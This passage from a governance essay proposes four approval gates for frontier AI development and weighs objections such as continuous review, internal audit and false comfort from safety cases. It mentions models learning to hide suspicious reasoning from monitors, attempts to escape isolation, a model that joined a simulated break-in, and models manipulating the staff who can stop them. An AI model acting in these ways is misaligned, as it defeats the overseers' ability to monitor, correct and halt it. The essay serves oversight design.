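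Because a lab's stages overlap, a project team could avoid a gate by saying its model is still in research. The lab could prevent this by tying each gate to something the team needs from someone else, such as more computing power, access to company systems or permission to serve customers.

Competitors may not wait even for a fast review. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's policy at the time let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. OpenAI has promised to halt development at its highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but that promise is voluntary, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). A law that applied to every lab would reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting, although developers in other countries might still go ahead.

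The approval rule can also depend on how hard a mistake would be to undo. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a simple majority of the board for low-risk, reversible decisions and a larger majority for ones that may be irreversible. On a board of seven, for example, a rule requiring five votes would let three members block the publication of a model's weights.

### Objections to gates

#### Continuous review may be better

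Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous review, partly because evaluators who stay can check whether a fix works. A fixed review date also gives staff time to tidy up documents and prepare for questions. Unannounced visits would help, but labs may struggle to accommodate them because visitors need security checks and supervised access.

These are good reasons to keep reviewers inside the lab, but the lab can also have gates. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and a new plant also needs a licence before it can operate. Without a gate, evaluators might report the same weakness every week while the lab kept expanding the model's use. A gate sets a date by which someone must accept the risk, reduce it or stop.

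#### Separate gates may hide connections

*Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, proposes splitting a safety case by stage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects to this. For example, if training penalises a model for writing down suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to hide them, and the company's monitors will miss them months later. Reviewers who looked only at the finished model and its monitors might not find the cause.

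The lab can answer this objection by keeping a single safety case throughout the model's life. At each gate, the team would add new evidence and explain which earlier claims it affects, and the reviewers could reopen any part of the case. The document would grow long, so reviewers would need a short list of the claims that have changed.

Even a single safety case can leave out an important part of the system. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers first decide what belongs to the system and what belongs to its surroundings. If they draw this boundary too narrowly, some risks that the designer is responsible for go unexamined. For an AI lab, the boundary should include the networks, tools and scoring systems around the model.

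#### Internal audit may cost less

Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board. They can see sensitive information without the lab giving outsiders access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* finds that audits of governance, such as whether a lab follows its release rules, cost relatively little and cause few delays. Audits of the models themselves need scarce specialists, cause more delays and go out of date fastest.

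Internal audit is therefore a good way to check that gate reviews took place, that the right person approved each plan and that the team met the conditions. It is a weaker substitute for outside review of the model, because the auditors work for the same company as the people they check. The paper acknowledges that real independence is hard to maintain in fast-moving companies still run by their founders. It suggests that outside specialists could work under an internal chief auditor. This would add expertise, but the company would still choose its reviewers.

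#### Reviews may give false comfort

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) opposes letting outside auditors block a model if they find the argument for its safety unconvincing. Westover argues that it is risky to wait until a deployment would be dangerous before slowing down, because slowing down may take longer than expected. Blocking deployment also doesn't stop thieves from taking a lab's research ideas.

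Earlier gates and stronger security would partly answer these points. It is harder to answer Westover's other objection, that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to argue convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Under pressure to continue, auditors might accept a confusing argument, and the lab would carry on with "a stamp of approval". The independently approved safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft missed a fatal fire risk.

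If nobody can make a convincing case, the consistent response is to stop the plan. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. An approver who never stops a plan is probably not applying the standard. Lawmakers and customers should treat an approval as a judgement about a particular use on a particular date, since the same model may be dangerous with different tools or permissions.

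### An example with four gates

The following design is one way to combine these features. The times are illustrative and are based on a small outside team already working inside the lab. A separate body assigns this team and pays it from a common fund. The approver is usually a safety committee of seven board members who do not manage the company.

| | Before a large training run | Before large-scale reinforcement learning | Before internal deployment | Before release |
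|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Can the lab secure and contain the model it expects to produce? | Could training reward dangerous behaviour, and would anyone notice? | Can staff use the model without it escaping control or causing serious damage? | Will the safeguards work for these users and this form of release? |
| **Evidence** | Forecasts of dangerous abilities, errors in past forecasts, tests of security already in place | Tests of the base model, a random sample of training tasks, attempts to defeat isolation and monitoring | Tests of several checkpoints, a list of systems the model can reach, a trial shutdown | Records of internal use, outside tests, attacks on the safeguards, a plan for recall |
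| **Reviewer** | The resident team and a security specialist | The resident team | The resident team and a specialist in deceptive behaviour | The resident team and a second outside team |
| **Approver** | The safety committee | The head of safety, or the committee if reviewers object | The safety committee | The safety committee, by five votes of seven, and a regulator if the law requires it |
| **Time allowed** | 14 days | 5 days | 5 days | 14 days |
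| **What reopens it** | A security breach, a much larger run or abilities well above forecast | A new reward method, a monitoring failure or an attempted escape | New tools or permissions, weaker monitoring or a new kind of failure | Further training, new tools, publication of the weights or a serious incident |

Before the first gate, the lab would set pairs of thresholds, one for the model's abilities and one for its safeguards, as Campos and colleagues propose. If a model scored above a certain level on a hacking test, for instance, its safeguards would have to block a certain share of attacks. If they could not, development would stop until they could. Campos and colleagues think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable, as they do in aviation, where the US standard allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Until regulators do this for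 AI, the safety committee should set the limit before seeing the test results and publish any later change.

The second gate would also cover large experiments in which models attack software, even if they involve no training. Otherwise, a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in could go ahead between gates. Sampling training tasks at random would make it harder for the team to show reviewers only the good ones. Anthropic reviews its own training tasks for bad incentives, but Charnock and colleagues report that it missed some problematic tasks before training.

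At the third gate, the committee would first approve limited use by a small group. Wider use would need another decision, because some failures appear only during real work. Reviewers should also recreate past incidents. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in a model called Hacker-Opus, but the model showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

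At release, the second team would run some of its own tests before reading the first team's conclusions. This would make both teams less likely to miss the same problem, though they still might if they had trained in the same methods.

The reviewers would send their report to the approver and the project team at the same time. The approver could overrule the reviewers only in writing and would publish the reasons within 30 days. Internal auditors would check each year that the lab had not skipped a gate.

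The lab also needs a way to stop between gates. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could pause a training run, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. One designated person would carry out the order and, while on duty, would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

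If work stopped throughout each review, the four gates would add 38 days to a model's development, about a third of the 110-day interval between major releases. If the resident team did most of its work during the lab's own preparations, and each gate stopped the project for only the last two days of its review, the delay would total eight days, or about 7% of the interval. A plan that failed a gate would take longer, and a rival without gates would gain at least that much time.
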